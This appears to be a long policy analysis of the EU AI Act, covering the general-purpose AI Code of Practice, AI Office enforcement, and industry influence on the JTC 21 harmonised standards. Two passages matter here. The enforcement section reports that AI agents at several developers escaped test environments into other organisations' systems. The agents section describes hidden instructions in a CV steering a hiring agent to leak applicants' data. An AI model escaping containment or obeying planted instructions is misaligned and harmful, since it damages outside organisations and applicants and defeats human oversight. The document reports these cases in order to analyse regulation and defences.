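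Better access doesn't prove that the companies changed the text, but one change fits the complaint. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, whereas the final chapter doesn't include it among the four risks that every signatory must assess. A developer may still have to consider it if its own analysis identifies the risk. The published text doesn't show whether the change came from company lobbying, political pressure from the US government, or the experts' own decision that discrimination belonged elsewhere in the Act.

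Meta attended the workshops and then rejected the Code because it found the final version too demanding. This is also some evidence against the idea that industry got what it wanted, but it doesn't rule out that companies weakened the text.

### The first test of adherence

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require safety measures and, ultimately, have a model withdrawn from the EU market. The maximum fine for a large developer is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, the same as for large providers of high-risk systems. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

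The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August.

The first serious cases arose because, in 2026, AI agents at several developers got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

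In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the subjects: how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are encouraging for anyone worried about paper compliance, because a company can't answer them by pointing to a well-written framework and has to say what went wrong and what it did next.

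On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Signing the Code has therefore not spared either company close scrutiny. If the Commission finds a breach, it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine, which could help or hurt them. A company that had an accident despite keeping its commitments could argue for leniency. If it had ignored them, the Commission would have a written list of precautions the company knew about and didn't take.

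The cases may not resolve this question, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

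The Commission's reading fits the purpose of Article 55 better, since a model that can attack other companies' computers is dangerous before anyone sells it. But the structure of the Act gives the lawyers some support. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares as product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market. A company might also have promised more in the Code than the Act requires, in which case the Commission could point to a broken promise but might have no breach of the law to punish.

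Withdrawing a model could also achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin noted that a provider can say it has shut down that model and now uses another. He suggested checking whether companies follow their commitments under the Code and clarifying which precautions regulators could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company fixes the problem.

In the open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell go further on verification. They wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that ability, the AI Office would be much like an auditor who reads procedures on an agreed date.

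### Agents under the high-risk standards

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human involvement, usually by connecting a language model to tools such as email or a database. The Act doesn't define the term. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated products. The model falls under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The agent is an AI system, and the high-risk rules cover it if its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

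Suppose a firm uses an OpenAI model to build an agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants, books interviews and sends rejections. Like other hiring tools, the agent is high-risk, so the firm must meet Articles 9 to 15. OpenAI's signature on the Code doesn't count towards those requirements. The documentation OpenAI has to provide can help the firm understand the model, but the firm still has to test whether its agent treats parents fairly.

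JTC 21's draft standards don't depend on a particular technology, so they apply to agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, the risk management draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptable a system is. But agents make several of the Act's requirements harder to meet.

Human oversight is the most obvious example. With ordinary ranking software, a recruiter can disagree with the list before anything happens. If an AI agent sends 480 rejections on Thursday and the recruiter reviews the remaining 20 candidates on Friday, she can't do much for the 480 already rejected. A useful oversight standard would have to help providers decide which actions must wait for a person.

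Security risks also become more serious. Hidden instructions in a CV could improve one applicant's ranking, but an agent with access to email and the personnel database might also follow instructions to send out other applicants' data. Nannini and colleagues argue that limits on an agent's access should be enforced outside the language model. For example, the firm could give the agent an account that opens only the CVs for one vacancy, which is much safer than telling the model not to look at the others. Researchers have catalogued many such attacks, but their findings came too late for the cybersecurity draft that Nannini and colleagues examined in January 2026.

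An agent can also change after testing. If it remembers recruiters' feedback, it may treat applicants differently in June than in January. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but a firm that can't trace how its agent has changed can't tell whether it needs one. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable changes in behaviour cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. That seems right, because the January test results would no longer apply to the agent in use. A firm can avoid the problem by switching off the agent's memory or by logging and retesting each change, although this may remove some of the agent's appeal.

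The Future Society, a think tank, is more pessimistic and expects the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", as Nannini and colleagues report. Such a gap would matter more once the Commission cites the standards. If it cites an oversight standard as fully covering Article 14, and the standard has no rule about actions an agent takes before anyone reviews them, an authority would have to start by presuming that the recruitment agent complies, including on the day it sent the 480 rejections.

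## Who writes the standards, and who has influence?

National standards bodies appoint the experts who write the AI Act standards, and the experts or their employers generally pay for their participation. Large companies have the most ways to influence a draft, because they can pay staff to attend for years and can join the national committees of several countries. Their effect on the text is much less clear. Nobody has published a reliable count of the experts by employer, and in the two best-documented disputes, JTC 21 moved away from international wording that large technology companies had helped to write.

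### How a draft moves through JTC 21

A German maker of hiring software that wants to influence the standard on bias can join DIN, the German standards body, by paying a membership fee. DIN can then appoint one of the firm's engineers to a JTC 21 working group.

The first of these five groups advises on strategy. The second drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The third drafts those on data and bias, the fourth drafts the trustworthiness framework, and the fifth drafts the cybersecurity standard. The engineer would join the third group, where she would speak for herself and her employer rather than for Germany. She could propose a paragraph or object to someone else's. The group's convenor, who runs its meetings, judges when the experts have reached consensus.

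Once the group has a draft, the national standards bodies take over. Under the "national delegation principle", each body gathers interested parties from its country in a "mirror committee", seeks a consensus there and presents one position at European level, according to HLF Workstream 3 (2024), part of an EU forum on standardisation. CEN and CENELEC have 34 national members, and larger countries' votes count for more, so Germany has more influence on the result than Malta. The hiring firm can also speak in DIN's mirror committee, which gives it a second chance to shape the outcome.

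EU law recognises four stakeholder organisations: Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of training slides, these organisations can join any working group with the same rights as other experts, but they are only observers in the technical committee. They can also file a favourable or unfavourable opinion on a draft. The national bodies see this opinion while they are voting, but it doesn't count towards the result.

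In its part of the slides, ETUC describes this right as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and says it hardly uses it. To change a vote, ETUC has to persuade the national bodies, but it doesn't have an expert in each of the 34 countries.

### Where participants can change the outcome

The first opportunity for influence is to supply the text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, for *Bias baked in* (January 2025), that work on a standard often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on bias can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the standards and at most five write them. If that is typical, one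 additional writer has far more influence than ten people who only receive the documents.

Convenors have influence because they judge whether experts have reached consensus. If 15 experts accept a clause and three object, the convenor can record consensus or keep the discussion open until the three get a concession.

Regular attendance also matters, and a large company with offices in several EU countries can multiply its presence by joining each country's standards body and trying to place an employee in each delegation. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had supported very similar views, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts who worked for the same company but represented different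 countries defend each other's comments. A newcomer from a non-profit, by contrast, waited nine months to get access to the documents.

These accounts come from a few insiders, most of them critical of industry's role. But the rules they describe make such behaviour easy, because participants in a meeting hear an expert's name and country, and consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

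The last opportunity is the vote, which depends on who sits in the mirror committees. A few national bodies publish their lists, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members:

| National committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | More than half | About 20% | 2 of 89 members |
| Netherlands | 30 of 52 members | Not given | Fewer organisations than the number of Philips branches on the list |

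Industry's majority is better documented at national level than in JTC 21 itself. Many countries also do little to broaden participation. In HLF Workstream 3's *Annexes survey results* (2024), eight of 14 EU member states said they had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in national standardisation.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed, not their employer's, but can decide how firmly to argue for it. One JTC 21 expert said that a delegate can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object, or support a proposal without conviction.

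### Two counts of the membership

Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people who took part in JTC 21. Of these, 78 (55%) worked for companies or consultancies, 54 for the former and 24 for the latter. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society.

By contrast, in February 2026 the European Commission cited to the European Ombudsman an internal questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

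| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Questionnaire cited by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Launched 14 March 2025 |
| Source | LinkedIn profiles and posts, and other web pages | Answers from JTC 21 participants to its task group on inclusiveness |
| Coverage | 143 people, when more than 200 experts were registered | The Commission gave no number of answers or response rate |
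| Main grouping | Companies and consultancies | Civil society, authorities, academics and independents |
| Result | 55% | More than half |

Both results could accurately describe the same committee, depending largely on how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with companies, because companies hire them, but a self-employed consultant could reasonably have chosen "independent" on the questionnaire. In Corporate Europe Observatory's list, 65 of the 143 people worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If those 65 belonged to the Commission's four groups and only seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, the four groups would have a majority of 72 to 71.

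The campaigners' sample is also incomplete. If there were exactly 200 registered experts and all 143 people were among them, 57 were missing. Industry's share of the full committee could then range from 39%, if none of the missing experts worked for companies or consultancies, to 68%, if they all did. There may be a bias in who mentions JTC 21 online, since a consultant can attract clients by advertising a seat on the committee and a civil servant has less to gain, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect one. The campaigners also couldn't confirm everyone's membership, but several insiders thought the list looked accurate.

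The questionnaire has the opposite weakness, because it covered people inside the committee but nobody outside knows how many answered. As an invented example, suppose 120 of 200 experts work for industry. If 40% of them answer and 75% of the other 80 do, the survey has 48 answers from industry and 60 from everyone else. Industry would then appear to make up 44% of the committee instead of 60%. Such a difference in response rates is plausible, because an ETUC-led task group sent out the questions and experts who care about inclusiveness had more reason to reply.

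The Commission's position also changed. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), sent on 8 January, acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The Commission had no official figures then either. Membership may have changed over the next two months, but the different method more likely explains most of the gap.

In the September 2025 edition of its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), ETUC promised a summary of the survey in the next issue. The November issue did not include one. The results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, which outsiders can't open.

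Other publications don't settle how large the industry share is. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts it highest, describing the "vast majority" of participants as representatives of the AI industry. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes JTC 21's membership as "largely drawn from industry", but cites Kilian and colleagues for this, so it isn't a separate count.

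A proper count would need a list of experts with their employers and, for consultants, their clients. According to the Commission, the official list shows only which national body appointed each person. The code of conduct also forbids participants who use information from a meeting from revealing the other attendees or their affiliations. A better survey could estimate industry's share, but it would still count an expert who wrote half a standard the same as one who never attended a meeting.

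### Who holds the posts, and who pays

SBS, the organisation for small firms, convenes the second working group and so runs the meetings on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This complicates the claim that large technology companies control the process, but it doesn't mean that the standards will serve the public interest. A small firm that sells hiring software may want a cheap and undemanding standard as much as Microsoft does. Its interests differ from Microsoft's mainly over things like how much paperwork a company with 15 employees can manage.

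ETUC has led the inclusiveness task group since it began in January 2023, and an ANEC representative later became co-chair. ANEC has experts in all the working groups. According to the European Commission, ECOS appears to follow the AI work without participating actively in technical discussions. Other groups also take part, such as 5Rights, a children's rights organisation, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

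The EU helps fund participation in standardisation. The Commission's operating grants, which cover all standardisation work and not just AI, average €1.37 million a year for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. SBS received €1.65 million under a different type of grant. The StandICT.eu programme also funds individual experts. The Commission's evaluation of the standardisation system found that EU money mostly offsets what the four organisations spend on taking part.

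The grants have to support work on many subjects. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff overseeing standards for everything from hairdressers' gloves to wind turbines, plus about 14 to 17 experts in technical committees. Before joining a committee, it asks whether it can afford to take part for several years. It calls the system "pay to play" because companies can recover the cost by selling compliant products, while trade unions can't. Speaking to Corporate Europe Observatory as JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben agreed that large corporations typically have an advantage even when non-profit groups "mobilise everything they can".

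Most of the experts whom Galvagna interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute named the time commitment, the opaque and complicated process and the dominance of industry voices as barriers to civil society participation. Grants can pay for time, but newcomers would still lack the twenty years of experience that some company experts have.

### Texts that arrive from ISO and IEC

Some of the drafting happens outside Europe. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI, SC 42. CEN and CENELEC have agreements to give appropriate priority to international work, provided it meets European legal and market needs. In December 2023, 35% of all CEN standards and 81% of CENELEC standards were direct adoptions of ISO or IEC texts.

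JTC 21 relies on ISO/IEC texts less than CENELEC normally does. Even so, a progress chart from autumn 2024 showed that more than a third of the standards under development were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The chart listed an editor for seven of the ISO/IEC texts, and six of these editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM. A Huawei vice president chaired SC 42.

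An editor prepares the text that everyone else comments on. If the editor of a bias standard writes that providers "should" test for discrimination against parents, the sentence is a recommendation, and only requirements can support a presumption of conformity. A participant who wants a requirement has to persuade the others to change "should" to "shall". An expert active in both committees said that industry lobbying often kept ISO/IEC standards to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money.

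Stakeholder organisations can join any JTC 21 working group automatically but have no such right at ISO. The ETUC newsletter had to report on SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney from the meeting documents because none of its contributors could attend. SC 42 also leads a joint project on logging by AI systems, the subject of Article 12. A trade union that wants those logs to help a rejected applicant may therefore have to influence the text through a committee it has no automatic right to join.

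The Commission is less concerned. It points out that many Europeans help write ISO/IEC standards, sometimes with EU law in mind, and that it assesses any such standard before citing it.

### Can anyone trace a clause to a company?

The easiest way to show influence would be to compare a draft clause, a company's proposed change and the amended text. Corporate Europe Observatory had good reason to look for such a case but doesn't give one. Instead, it describes two disputes in which international wording met resistance.

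The first concerned ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard. A Microsoft employee had edited it in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the item. According to the expert active in both committees, there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for the quality management duties in Article 17. Other experts objected that it didn't fit the Act. The two sides eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line, keeping what they could and departing from it where necessary. This led to a separate European standard, EN 18286.

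The second dispute was about the ISO/IEC definition of risk. The same expert thought it would have let companies inappropriately weigh profit against human rights. Nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until JTC 21 considered using it for a legal purpose. The draft of EN 18286 defined risk in terms of harm instead.

In both cases the companies failed to get their starting text accepted, which is evidence against the claim that large technology companies simply get what they want. But the Commission also opposed ISO/IEC 42001 on both points, so the result doesn't show that civil society could have won alone. ISO/IEC 42001 remains in use, and JTC 21 later voted 21 to none, with 5 abstentions, to accept a proposal to adopt it directly as an ordinary European standard rather than a harmonised one.

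In other cases, we can see what changed but not who asked for it. The risk management draft originally included an annex cataloguing risks. By September 2025 the group had decided to move the catalogue into a separate document, and the ETUC's December newsletter reported that the group had set earlier contributions aside to finish the main standard sooner. Work on the catalogue was to resume in 2026. For a hiring firm, this could matter more than many formal requirements. If a standard listed career breaks as a source of unfair rankings, an assessor could ask why the firm had ignored them. Without the list, the firm can more easily say that nobody thought of the problem. Speed is a credible reason for the move, but a company that wanted fewer duties would also have welcomed it.

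The Commission has the most clearly documented influence. In autumn 2025, it reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and identified improvements the draft needed before it could give a presumption of conformity. The drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite. Commission officials don't vote, but experts who want the Commission to cite their standard have a strong reason to follow its advice.

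Smaller changes are almost impossible for outsiders to follow. An early draft of the risk management standard drew more than 1,300 comments from within the committee, and the quality management draft drew more than 1,100. The group then reviewed more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the risk draft. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the participating organisations. If a company used one of those comments to persuade the group to replace "shall" with "should", the public would see only the final wording.

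### Should the Commission write the contested standards?

Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy on responsible technology, proposed a different standard-setting process in 2025. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they think the present system works well for making products compatible and setting minimum levels of health and safety. They consider it unsuitable for standards that affect fundamental rights because it has too little public scrutiny, accountability and participation, so well-resourced companies can steer the content towards their commercial interests and weaken protection for the people affected.

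Yeung and Shaw recommend two tracks for setting standards. CEN and CENELEC would keep the first, which would cover compatibility and basic safety. The Commission would preside over the second and issue common specifications after a more open process. A standard would go to the second track if the provider's interests directly conflicted with those of the people affected, or if the need to protect those people were politically contentious.

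Hiring software belongs on the second track under this test. The provider wants a cheap product that employers will buy, while rejected applicants want fewer mistakes and a way to discover them. A standard for connecting the software to an employer's personnel database could stay on the first track. A cybersecurity standard is harder to place because it deals with a technical problem but also protects applicants' private data. Yeung and Shaw accept that someone still has to work out the exact criteria.

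The argument rests mostly on incentives and procedure. It shows that companies have the means and motive to weaken a standard, which is a good reason for safeguards even without a proven case of this happening. It gives less support to the claim that the current drafts are worse than ones the Commission would write.

The European Commission answers such criticism by saying that drafting needs highly technical people with industry experience, and that companies' active participation is reasonable because they will be the main users of the standards. This is partly right. Someone who has maintained a ranking model for five years knows that a software update can change its results, while a committee of lawyers might never think to require a new test after each update.

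But the need for industry knowledge doesn't explain why the public can't know who supplied it. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups, covering balanced membership, conflicts of interest and disclosure. The Commission objected that a ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers from JTC 21. That is a strong objection to the ban, but it doesn't apply to disclosure, because requiring everyone to disclose an employer or client would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

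Moving the work to the Commission might not remove companies' advantage either. Campaigners made a similar complaint about the Code of Practice, which Commission-appointed experts drafted. Common specifications would put an accountable public body in charge, but their quality would still depend on whom officials listened to.

### The October 2025 shortcut

By autumn 2025 the standards were already late, and the boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's technical work intervened. On 30 September they stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. At a meeting on 14–16 October they went further and adopted two exceptional measures, as CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced:

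- A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments.
- If a draft won its enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote.

The enquiry remained open to everyone. However, if the formal vote was skipped, the drafters would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If a trade union spotted a serious gap in a draft, CEN and CENELEC could then publish the draft unchanged, with only a promise to consider the gap later. Stakeholder organisations, which can file an opinion at both the enquiry and the formal vote, would also lose the second opportunity.

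In a letter described in MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), the leaders of several AI standards projects asked for a return to consensus and argued that groups of handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. Other members warned of serious unintended consequences, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were temporary and that they had consulted the stakeholder organisations.

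A small drafting group could reduce or increase the influence of companies that pay employees to take part. A company gains less from sending seven employees to one meeting if only a few people write the text. But the group had to consist of "already-active" experts, and it is easier to be active when an employer pays for the time. Much would depend on who chose the members, and CEN and CENELEC's announcement didn't name them.

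The ETUC newsletter reported in November that JTC 21's chair had worked with the convenors and project leaders on a plan to carry out the decision while taking the protesters' concerns into account. The newsletter didn't say what the plan changed. The committee met in Copenhagen later that month, with about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. At the meeting, the Commission supported the acceleration. A new calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments.

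The boards wanted the standards available by the end of 2026, but by late October of that year only EN 18286 had been published. National votes can matter even when the experts agree. The second working group agreed on the draft of EN 18286 unanimously on 14 October 2025, but the national bodies initially didn't give it enough votes at enquiry. A shortcut that depends on a positive enquiry couldn't help until the draft had won that vote.

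### Who gains from delay?

Companies that already sell high-risk systems benefit most directly from late standards. Legislators postponed the duties for hiring tools by 16 months, partly because the standards were late, and during that time a provider can sell its software without meeting those duties. The postponement harms applicants whom the software rejects.

The incentive was even stronger under the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, which tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. A company able to slow the committee could have postponed its own duties for a time. The final law uses fixed dates, so delaying the standards no longer postpones the duties unless legislators change the law again.

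Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were deliberately slowing JTC 21 to keep the work at ISO. They pointed to the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which delayed work on quality management for more than a year. The dispute is weak evidence of intent, because adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have been the quickest solution, and the companies that favoured it could say that their opponents caused the delay. Those opponents had good reasons to object, but the dispute would have taken time whichever side was right.

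A few companies could easily add weeks to a committee's work by submitting hundreds of comments. The risk draft received 1,300 comments, and spending five minutes on each would take about 108 hours, or 27 four-hour meetings. No public evidence shows that any company did this, and careful experts would also have had many comments on a first draft in a new field.

The Commission blames the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. In December 2025 the ETUC newsletter still included a call for more contributions to the standard on datasets, which suggests the problem is a lack of willing contributors rather than obstruction.

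Delays in the standards hurt many companies. *Making digital regulation work*, which summarises the interviews by Kilian and colleagues, estimates that a firm needs 6 to 12 months to implement one standard and finds that short deadlines are hardest on smaller organisations. A small hiring firm that waited for the risk management standard, due on 30 March 2027, would have eight months before its duties begin, and several other standards might arrive in the same period. If the Commission took as long to cite the risk management standard as it took to cite EN 18286, the firm would have a presumption of conformity on risk management from about mid-June.

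A large company with an expert in the working group can prepare much earlier than a small firm, because it sees confidential drafts before the enquiry and knows which clauses are likely to survive. It keeps this advantage until the drafting ends. Providers of biometric systems, large or small, have a reason to want the standards finished quickly, because cited standards would let them avoid a notified body.

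## Who can check or overrule the standards?

The European Commission has the most control over the standards, because a standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. National governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard, but the Commission decides how to respond. Members of the public can ask for a copy of a cited standard, but they can't see the minutes and working drafts that would show who shaped it. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration in how the Commission supervises the AI standards, though she suggested ways to make the process more transparent.

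### What the Commission looks for

Before citing a standard, the Commission reviews it against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission described the main criteria in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman:

- The requirements are coherent with EU law.
- The standard doesn't interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably.
- The text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
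- Other people can repeat the tests, and the results show objectively whether a product complies.
- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the firm.

A clause requiring hiring software to "work well for everyone" would not be clear enough. A much clearer clause would require the provider to run 2,000 pairs of CVs through the software, each pair differing only in a year of parental leave, and to report the average change in ranking, because another laboratory could repeat that test.

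For AI, two of the criteria are hard to satisfy together. Defining "sufficiently representative" in a standard means interpreting the law to some extent. If the standard leaves the term undefined, each provider has to choose its own meaning, which may be the kind of arbitrary choice the checklist is meant to prevent. The draft risk management standard has this problem, since it lets providers set their own limits. The Commission has already shown some flexibility by citing EN 18286, which is mostly about how firms work.

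The criteria deal mainly with how a standard is written. A clause that let a hiring tool reject 20% of qualified applicants could be clear and easy to test. The Commission says it will also assess whether a standard guarantees the protection the law requires. A reviewer would then have to decide whether 20% is too high, the political question that several JTC 21 experts felt they had no right to answer.

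### In-house reviewers

The Commission chose its own staff, from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre (its scientific service), to assess the harmonised standards for the AI Act. For other laws, it can hire outside consultants to do this. Seven officials are also registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law to the drafters.

The main advantage of having an official attend the meetings is that they can point out faults while the experts are still drafting. According to the Commission, when it relied on outside consultants, standards often reached it with faults that led to rejection or further revision.

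The drawback is that the reviewers are less independent. Five of the seven observers work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation, and the Commission is also relying on that unit for its assessment. An official who has spent two years advising a working group may find it hard to reject the result. The Commission says its reviewers have expertise in AI and standardisation, but its reply doesn't mention specialists in discrimination law, though reviewing a bias standard would surely require them.

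In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried out this approach by reviewing every draft harmonised standard for the AI Act. This was 21 months after the first request and two months before the original deadline. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. The reply doesn't specify whether the requirements were too general or too detailed, but too general seems more likely because the Commission had asked for objectively verifiable criteria.

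The Commission couldn't correct these problems itself. It can refuse to cite a standard or cite it with a restriction, but it can't rewrite the technical content. Its influence over drafters, as in the cybersecurity rewrite, comes from its power to refuse. However, refusing becomes harder as the legal deadlines approach. If the Commission rejected a data standard in October 2027, a replacement would almost certainly not be ready before hiring firms' duties begin in December.

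### Objections from governments and Parliament

Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a harmonised standard doesn't fully satisfy the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. The objector must give detailed reasons. The Commission consults experts and then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A committee of national representatives votes on that decision and can block it by a qualified majority. If the objection is made before citation, the committee's opinion is only advisory.

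The data standard in the earlier example omits disability. If its Annex ZA still listed the bias requirement as fully covered, the Irish government could object. If the Commission agreed, it could restrict the citation so that no provider gets a presumption of conformity on disability, while the clauses on sex and age keep their legal effect.

The people most affected can't start the procedure themselves, which is an obvious weakness. A trade union or a group of rejected applicants would have to persuade a government or a majority in Parliament to start it for them. They would also need evidence, which applicants rarely have. The Commission would then be judging a complaint about a standard it had itself approved.

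An enforcement case can also trigger a review of a standard. If the Commission finds that a national authority was right to restrict an AI system, and that a shortcoming in a harmonised standard caused the non-compliance, Article 81 of the AI Act requires it to use the procedure in Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012. A case about a single hiring tool could therefore change the presumption of conformity for every provider relying on that standard. Such cases will probably be rare, because authorities usually have easier arguments for a restriction.

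### When the Commission can write the rules itself

Common specifications, which create the same presumption as cited standards, are the strongest way to overrule the standards bodies. Article 41 of the AI Act sets two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and one of the following must be true:

- No European standards organisation accepted the request.
- The standards are late.
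- The standards insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns.
- The standards don't comply with the request.

Second, the Commission must not have cited a harmonised standard that covers the requirement, and must not expect to cite one within a reasonable period. It also has to consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry and civil society, and a committee of national representatives has to vote on the text.

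The first condition is already met for most high-risk requirements, because CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025. The second is debatable, because the Act doesn't define a "reasonable period" and the risk management standard is planned for March 2027.

The second condition also weakens the fundamental rights ground. Suppose the Commission cites a data standard in 2027, and evidence emerges in 2029 that tools following it discriminate against parents. On a literal reading, the citation prevents the Commission from adopting a common specification, so someone would first have to get the citation withdrawn. The fundamental rights ground is easiest to use before the Commission cites a standard, when nobody has seen how the standard works in practice.

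The Commission's power to adopt common specifications is also limited. For high-risk systems, Article 41 allows them only for the requirements in Section 2, so the Commission couldn't use them to replace EN 18286, which supports Article 17. For general-purpose AI models, the Commission would have to request a standard first, so adopting common specifications would take longer than its formal power suggests.

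Providers have less freedom to ignore a common specification than a standard, because they must justify that any other method they use is at least equivalent. Firm B, which designed its own bias tests in the earlier example, would have to compare them with the Commission's. If its tests measured a different kind of bias, Firm B could find it hard to show that they were equivalent, even if they were better.

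In February 2026 the Commission said it wasn't planning any common specifications for AI. It wanted to support JTC 21 because standardisation reflects the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by the delay, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to write, but it gives providers no presumption of conformity. And if the drafters don't expect the Commission to adopt common specifications, they have less reason to hurry or to make concessions on fundamental rights.

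### Who can read a standard

Standards bodies earn money by selling standards, so for a long time people generally had to pay to read rules with legal weight. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for the two organisations in case C-588/21 P. Building on *James Elliott*, it reasoned that the standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. It didn't decide whether copyright can protect standards. The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards, which now include EN 18286. A rejected applicant can therefore ask the Commission for the text and check what procedures a provider claiming to follow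 it should have.

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC, whose texts many European standards reproduce, objected to how the Commission applied the ruling. In late 2024 they challenged the Commission's release of such standards in the EU's General Court (case T-631/24), and the case was still pending in 2025. A judgment in their favour could restrict free access to AI standards based on international texts, but would probably matter less for EN 18286, which is a separate European text.

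The right to read a cited standard doesn't help anyone follow the drafting. The Commission gives several reasons for keeping the working documents closed:

- CEN and CENELEC hold the documents on their own platform, which doesn't list experts' employers, and their rules forbid sharing working documents with outsiders.
- A draft has no legal effect before citation, so the 2024 judgment doesn't apply to it. The same goes for minutes, agendas and experts' contributions.
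- Releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, which EU access law protects.

The Commission's argument that it doesn't hold the documents is weaker than it looks. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for agendas and minutes in May 2025, the Commission replied that the responsible department "does not receive agendas and minutes directly". But five officials in the unit that follows JTC 21 can log in to the platform. EU law gives the public access to documents that an institution holds, and the Commission might have had to explain why a file its staff can open doesn't count. Corporate Europe Observatory didn't ask it to review the refusal, so the argument wasn't tested.

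The 2024 judgment settles less than the Commission suggests. The European Ombudsman pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards and had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants.

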